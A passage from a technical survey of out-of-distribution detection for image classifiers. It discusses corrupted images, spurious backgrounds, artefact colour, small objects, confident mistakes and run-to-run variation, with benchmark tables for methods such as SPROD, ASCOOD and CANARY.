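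A rank correlation does not measure the size of a change. A fall in confidence from 0.90 to 0.89 counts as much as one from 0.90 to 0.10, so a value of −1 does not mean that the detector would flag many damaged images. The benchmark is also based on the assumption that damage should lower confidence, which suits finding damage better than finding novel classes. On novel classes, CODE had an average near-OOD AUROC of 80.0%, compared with 86.9% for nearest neighbours.

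### Corrupted images of novel classes

A worn camera also damages images of objects the classifier does not know. The damage might make these images easier to detect, since they are then unfamiliar in two ways. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* by applying 22 corruptions to OOD images while leaving the ID images clean. The classifier was a convolutional WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and each OOD collection had 1,000 images.

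Before corruption, the Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 7.3% on ImageNet photographs and 10.8% on VOC12, another set of object photographs. Blur and geometric changes increased these rates about fivefold, which would put them near 37% and 54%. Noise tended to lower the rates. Blur and geometric changes also made ODIN, a version of maximum softmax probability that slightly adjusts the image first, accept more of these photographs.

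The Mahalanobis results agree with those of Xu-Darme and colleagues, who also found that more blur made ID images score as more in-distribution with this detector. One possible explanation is that the detector had detected the photographs partly by their fine detail. Song and colleagues had shrunk them to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels, which can leave unusually sharp edges. Blur removes such edges, and geometric changes that compute new pixels from old ones also remove them to some extent. But shrinking cannot be the whole explanation, because a third set of shrunken photographs, collected from the internet, had an FPR95 of 76.5% even before corruption, and the same changes lowered it slightly.

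### Corrupted images as graded outliers

Corrupted images can also help train a detector, either as in-distribution or as out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. In *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021) found that on CIFAR-100, either choice improved the detection of novel classes but made the classifier less accurate. Treating every corrupted image as OOD lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 76.6%.

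Their solution is to grade the images. They first train an ordinary classifier on clean images and measure its accuracy a on each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. They then train a new classifier from scratch on clean images and corrupted ones, with these target probabilities for a corrupted image:

- a for the true class
- (1 − a)/(K − 1) for each of the other K − 1 classes

With ten classes and a measured accuracy of 55%, the targets are 55% for the true class and 5% for each of the others. The target is close to an ordinary label when the damage is slight and becomes almost uniform when it is severe. All images with the same corruption and severity get the same target probability for the true class, even if some are much easier to recognise than others.

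During training, the method corrupts about a fifth of the images and chooses the combinations so that the grades cover the whole range evenly. At test time, its score is the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes. The score does not use the arrangement of positions. The method retrains the classifier but adds no second model at test time.

The table gives average FPR95 on a WideResNet, with other image collections as OOD data. Outlier Exposure trains on a large set of real images as OOD examples:

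| Training source | Ordinary training, entropy | Gram | Outlier Exposure | Graded corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.22% | 19.10% | 4.72% | 7.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.81% | 29.39% | 57.18% | 13.96% |
| Food-101 | 88.23% | 24.38% | 19.98% | 14.56% |
| House numbers | 26.65% | 6.00% | 0.03% | 0.56% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-100 hardly changed, at 79.21% compared with 79.28% for ordinary training. But the averages cover widely varying results, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across OOD collections and training runs when CIFAR-100 was the training source.

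Techapanurak and colleagues also trained with one type of corruption at a time on CIFAR-100. Elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions, gave an FPR95 of 22.12%. Thirteen of the other fourteen types gave between 61% and 74%, hardly better than ordinary training. Elastic distortion moves parts of the image relative to each other, so the network might have learned how those parts normally fit together. But elastic distortion also interpolates pixel values, much as resizing does, and the test collections included resized scenes and objects. The network may therefore have learned to recognise traces of interpolation instead. A test on images that had not been resized would help to separate the two explanations.

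## Where the detectors fail

Counterintuitively, small artefacts are often harder to detect the less they resemble anything in the training images. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (February 2026) tested 40 detectors on photographs of skin lesions that contained ink marks or colour charts, which were absent from the training photographs. Most detectors found lesion-coloured artefacts more easily than black, green or purple ones. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

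### Artefacts unlike the object

The classifiers had learned to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. To measure similarity, the researchers compared the average colour of each kind of artefact with the average colour of a lesion, a reddish brown. Red, orange and yellow charts counted as similar, and blue, green, black and grey ones as dissimilar. For ink, only red counted as similar. These are some of the AUROCs for a ResNet-18:

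| Detector | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureNorm | 75.1% | 52.9% | 62.4% | 58.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.7% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Gram | 80.3% | 72.7% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| ViM | 75.3% | 74.5% | 65.2% | 64.0% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |

Detectors that use hidden features lost an average of 7.1 points when the artefact had a dissimilar colour, compared with 1.5 for those that use the output or the penultimate layer. The missed artefacts matter because purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ink lowered it by 9.

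The ink results are less certain than they look. Only 22 photographs contain red ink and no other colour of ink, and repeating the test with 25 trained networks does not enlarge that sample. The researchers also used the test images to choose the best layer for each kind of artefact. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* shows that at some layers the Mahalanobis distance detects red ink no better than purple or black.

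Two further experiments provide stronger evidence. In the first, the researchers turned the red, orange and yellow charts black without changing their texture. This lowered AUROC from 96.7% to 93.8% for Mahalanobis and from 62.4% to 46.5% for FeatureNorm. In the second, they trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, and added small squares to the test images. Mahalanobis detected bright squares better than dark ones, by 6.31% on average. When the researchers trained the classifiers on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts, Mahalanobis detected dark squares better, by 4.28%. The squares were the same in both cases, so the reversal must come from what the classifiers had learned.

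(A test on metal nuts adds little. The paper's results count black ink as similar to the metal, but its colour measurements count it as dissimilar, and there are only eight images of each colour.)

The proposed explanation is that detectors weigh directions in feature space differently. The Mahalanobis detector divides each deviation by the usual spread in that direction. Suppose a black mark moves the features by 6 in a direction where ID images have a standard deviation of 6, and a red mark moves them by 3 where the standard deviation is 1. The squared distances are 1 and 9, so the detector rates the red mark as more abnormal even though it moves the features less. In the trained networks, the directions that best separated artefacts by colour tended to have high variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

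The researchers tried two remedies. Varying brightness, contrast and saturation during training gave mixed results, and strong variation cost 5.5 points of classification accuracy. The other remedy removes the five directions most sensitive to artefact colour from the feature vector F:

F_new = F − UUᵀF

The researchers found the five directions, which are the columns of U, with the colour charts and then tested on ink. Removing these directions raised AUROC on dissimilar ink from 63.6% to 75.8% for Mahalanobis and from 52.9% to 74.5% for FeatureNorm. Mahalanobis stayed near 77% on red ink. But removing ten directions instead of five lowered the Mahalanobis result on red ink to 53.7%, and another detector, XOOD-M, got worse on both kinds of ink.

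Finding these directions requires example artefacts in both similar and dissimilar colours, and a designer who has such examples could also train on them directly. The method also addresses only colour. The study did not vary shape or texture, so it does not show whether an artefact shaped unlike a lesion would be equally easy to miss.

### Backgrounds tied to labels

The classifier may also have learned to rely on something other than the object. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) used Waterbirds, a set of composite images that place water birds and land birds against water or land. They varied the share r of training birds that appeared against the matching background. The background is uninformative about the label at r = 0.5 but predicts it correctly 90% of the time at r = 0.9.

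The most difficult OOD images were scenes of water and land with no bird in them. The table gives FPR95 for the energy score on a ResNet-18, averaged over four runs:

| OOD images | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and land without birds | 59.89% | 74.22% | 74.39% |
| Other scenes (iSUN) | 19.69% | 43.22% | 57.40% |
| Other scenes (LSUN) | 22.60% | 43.30% | 52.68% |
| House numbers | 15.32% | 25.53% | 43.89% |

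The classifier labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the empty land scenes "landbird", so it clearly used the background. But the first row is weaker evidence about the effect of r than it seems, because the standard deviation between runs was about 12 points. With four runs per setting, chance could plausibly account for much of the 14.5-point rise. The rise of almost 38 points on iSUN is much harder to attribute to chance.

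The detector also accepted 60% of the empty scenes at r = 0.5, when the background did not help predict the label. Water and land were still familiar because every training picture contained one or the other. Breaking the link between background and label would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Changing the score helps mainly with the easier images. At r = 0.7, the Mahalanobis and Gram detectors accepted less than 1% of the images in the last three rows, but 69.35% and 58.25% of the empty scenes. Ming and colleagues found the same weakness in a hair-colour classifier trained on CelebA, where most people with grey hair are men. The classifier labelled 86.5% of bald men "grey hair", and the energy score accepted 71.28% of them as ID. The misleading cue here is the appearance of the face, so the problem is not limited to backgrounds.

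### Separate prototypes for rare backgrounds

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a post-hoc remedy called SPROD. It represents each class by several average feature vectors, or prototypes:

1. Divide every training feature vector by its length and average the vectors of each class.
2. Assign each training image to the class with the nearest average. Within each true class, make one group of the correctly assigned images and one for each wrong class, and average each group.
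3. Move every image to the nearest group of its own class, and compute the averages again.

The OOD score is the negative distance to the nearest prototype. The method assumes that a water bird mistaken for a land bird is probably standing on land, so it uses misclassified images to find rare combinations of bird and background without background labels.

An invented example with two features shows what the extra prototypes do. The first feature is 0 for water and 10 for land. The second is 0 for a water bird and 5 for no bird. If 90% of the water birds are on water, their average is (1, 0). A water bird on land, at (10, 0), lies 9 from this average, but an empty lake, at (0, 5), lies only 5.1 from it. The detector would therefore reject the known bird before the lake. With separate prototypes at (0, 0) and (10, 0), the bird's distance falls to 0. The lake's distance hardly changes, from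 5.1 to 5, but the detector can now use a stricter threshold because it no longer has to accept birds that lie far from a prototype.

SPROD was tested on features from networks that had not trained on the biased pictures. With a ResNet-50, its FPR95 on Waterbirds was 4.7%, but ordinary nearest neighbours reached 4.8%, so most of the success there must come from the features. The clearest gain was on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car. FPR95 there was 19.0% for SPROD and 39.0% for the next best detector, Mahalanobis. On Spurious ImageNet, whose images show things like bird feeders without the birds, SPROD did worse than SHE, with an FPR95 of 58.0% compared with 52.6%.

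On CelebA, SPROD still accepted 93.7% of the bald men. Zohrabi and colleagues also found that training the network further on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based detectors. This is a problem because classifiers have usually already been trained on biased images.

### Training on altered objects

*Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) introduces ASCOOD, which, unlike KIRBY, retrains the classifier itself. During training, it makes artificial OOD images by damaging the object and keeping the background. It estimates which pixels matter most to the correct class, alters them strongly, and trains the network to give the resulting image equal probabilities for all classes. It also rescales each feature vector to a fixed spread to limit overconfidence.

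The table compares AUROC on images that contain the misleading cue but no known object:

| Remedy and dataset | Energy | Best other detector | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPROD, Waterbirds | 62.0% | 98.6% (nearest neighbours) | 98.8% |
| SPROD, CelebA | 45.4% | 57.8% (Mahalanobis) | 61.6% |
| ASCOOD, Waterbirds | 77.7% | 91.9% (SCALE) | 97.5% |
| ASCOOD, CelebA | 82.5% | 85.4% (CIDER) | 86.5% |

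The two remedies cannot be ranked from these figures. The energy score differs by 37 points between the two CelebA tests, so the networks or the test conditions must differ a great deal. Within its own tests, ASCOOD made a large difference on Waterbirds and a small one on CelebA, and it cost almost no classification accuracy. (Regmi's false positive rates follow OpenOOD's reversed definition, so they are not comparable with SPROD's FPR95.)

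ASCOOD depends on the network to locate the object. If a network has learned to recognise water birds by the water, the pixels that most affect its prediction may be water, and ASCOOD would then damage the background and keep the bird. This did not happen in Regmi's examples from Waterbirds, which show altered birds. This failure would be most likely where the background predicts the label almost perfectly, which is also where ASCOOD is most needed.

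### Small objects in familiar scenes

Detectors that average each channel over the feature map can miss an unfamiliar object that fills little of the image. Suppose the object raises a channel's response by 5 wherever it appears, and the channel's mean has a standard deviation of 0.3 across ID images. An object that covers a tenth of the feature map raises the mean by 0.5, or 1.7 standard deviations. One that covers a hundredth raises it by 0.05, or 0.17 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from normal variation.

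The skin photographs fit this pattern. Colour charts that covered more than a tenth of the image gave a nearly perfect AUROC for every colour, so Invisible Gorilla left them out of the comparison. The squares in the chest X-rays covered 1% of the image, about 22 by 22 pixels at the network's input size. That is less than the area of one position in a seven-by-seven feature map, although each position also responds to the pixels around it.

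Neither test shows how detection changes with size alone. The large and small charts were in different photographs, and the squares all had the same area. Both tests also used artefacts added to a picture of a known object. A photograph of a familiar street with a small unfamiliar animal raises a further difficulty, because the classifier's label may be correct for the street, but the operator may still want to know about the animal.

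Scoring each location separately and keeping the highest score would address this, but it causes the false alarms covered in "Scoring patches, object parts and backgrounds". Labelling regions, such as "lesion" and "surrounding skin", would reduce these false alarms, but someone has to define the regions for each task.

### Novel classes with familiar parts

A new model of aircraft has wings, windows and an engine, all in roughly the usual places. Regmi tested classifiers of aircraft and cars on novel classes that closely resemble the known ones. These are some of the AUROCs:

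| Detector | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.5% | 87.1% |
| Energy | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Rotation prediction | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| Gram | 43.5% | 55.7% |
| ASCOOD | 89.8% | 91.9% |

The Gram detector performs worse than chance on aircraft, perhaps because different airliner models produce nearly the same combinations of channel responses. Rotation prediction does not help much either, presumably because a network can detect an aircraft's orientation without identifying its model.

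ASCOOD does best here, but it scored higher, at 99.84%, when the aircraft classifier was given ordinary photographs of things other than aircraft. So its remaining errors occur mostly because the unfamiliar images resemble the ones the classifier was trained on.

One of Regmi's ablations shuffled the important pixels instead of altering them, which kept their colours but destroyed their arrangement. AUROC fell to 83.9% on aircraft and 85.4% on cars, both slightly below the ordinary energy score. Shuffled pixels are perhaps too easy to reject, since the network can learn that scrambled texture is unfamiliar and still accept a new aircraft whose texture is intact. Jigsaws with larger pieces preserve more of the parts, but the resulting images still look broken, unlike images of a novel aircraft.

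CoOD's check of named parts did much better on birds, but it works only if the difference is in a part that a person or language model listed.

### Variation between training runs

Two networks with the same design and training images can classify known objects equally well but respond differently to unfamiliar ones. Training rewards correct labels on the training images and constrains little else.

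The house numbers in the Waterbirds experiment are an extreme case of variation between training runs. At r = 0.9, FPR95 had a mean of 43.89% and a standard deviation of 23.80 points over four runs. Networks within one standard deviation of the mean would accept between 20% and 68% of the house numbers as in-distribution, and someone who trains only one network would not know where in that range it falls.

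Some methods vary more between runs than others. In Regmi's test on empty Waterbirds scenes, CIDER, which trains the network to form compact groups of features, had a standard deviation of 7.9 AUROC points, compared with 0.7 for maximum softmax probability and 0.1 for ASCOOD. A lead of two or three points over CIDER in one run would therefore mean very little. Szyc (2022), in *Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, likewise concluded that a slight change in a convolutional network's state can drastically affect how well a detector works, and advised caution with published results.

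Repeating the training shows how large the variation is but does not reduce it, while averaging the predictions of several networks might reduce it. In the skin-lesion study, an ensemble of five networks raised the AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 68.7% to 72.4% on dissimilar ink. An ensemble of this size requires five times the training and five runs per image, and it can still be wrong where all its networks learned the same misleading background. Because results vary between training runs, a detector needs a new test after every retraining, even if the design and the training images stay the same.

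### Confident mistakes

Maximum softmax probability misses an error when the classifier is confident in the wrong label. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) say this happens partly because the score reflects so little of the feature vector. For a transformer with 768 features, a small change to the vector in 767 of 768 independent directions can leave the top probability almost unaffected. An unusual image can therefore differ from the training images in many ways without lowering the classifier's confidence.

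Their post-hoc detector, CANARY, adds some of the missing information:

1. Take the training images that the classifier labels correctly and find the 512 directions in which their features vary most.
2. Remove those directions from every feature vector, leaving a residual.
3. Measure the distance from the test image's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class.
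4. Convert this distance and the top probability to percentiles, s_r and s_m, using correctly classified validation images.
5. Combine them with a weight w, also chosen on validation images.

S(x) = w log s_m + (1 − w) log s_r

With w = 0.9, an image with s_m = 0.9 and s_r = 0.05 scores −0.39, while one with s_m = s_r = 0.7 scores −0.36. The second image ranks higher, although the classifier is less confident about it, because its features are more typical of the predicted class.

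Shin and Kim tested whether the score ranks correct labels above wrong ones on corrupted, artistic and unusually difficult photographs of known classes. This is the goal of finding mistakes, and the results say nothing direct about novel classes. The table gives average AUROC:

| Network | Maximum softmax probability | CANARY |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.37% | 85.45% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.31% | 85.76% |
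| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.18% | 84.06% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.15% | 79.59% |

CANARY's gains are small but very consistent. Across five ImageNet networks, each tested under 77 conditions, it matched or beat maximum softmax probability in 379 of 385 cases, and its worst loss was 0.02 points. Other feature-based detectors sometimes lost far more. These averages cover all errors, though, so they do not measure how many confident errors CANARY catches.

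The method helps most where the original confidence score is worst. On the two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, the residual alone had an AUROC of only 55% to 57%, and CANARY gave nearly all the weight to the ordinary confidence. The method also cannot help when an image is typical of the wrong class in every direction it measures. A wolf photographed so that all its features match a husky's would leave no unusual residual. Images optimised against a detector can also evade it, even if it works well on ordinary photographs.

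### Failures and spatial scale

These failures are easier to test for once it is clear which spatial information the detector uses. The matches below are partly inferred, since most of the experiments did not vary one scale at a time:

| Detector relies on | Failure to expect | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Texture and colour, pooled over the image | Misses artefacts whose colour falls in a high-variance direction | The same artefact in several colours |
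| Averages over the whole image | Misses small objects | The same object at several sizes |
| Texture and separate parts | Accepts similar novel classes | Known parts in new arrangements, and closely related classes |
| Context | Accepts familiar backgrounds without the object | Empty backgrounds, and known objects in rare places |
| Pooled features of the predicted class | Accepts confident errors with typical features | Mislabelled images with high confidence |

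Likelihoods are also misleading at the scale of texture ("Predicting part of an image from its surroundings"), where detectors can mistake the effects of file processing for novelty ("Tests on classes absent from training") and blur can hide real novelty ("Tests on corrupted images"). Variation between runs isn't tied to one scale, because the classifier may learn a different mixture of cues in each run.

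Adding a score from a second spatial scale does not always correct the errors of the first. If a texture detector misses a new species of water bird, a context score will not help when the bird is on a lake, and the familiar water may even make the combined score worse. Checking the bird's parts or shape could help if the new species differs in either.
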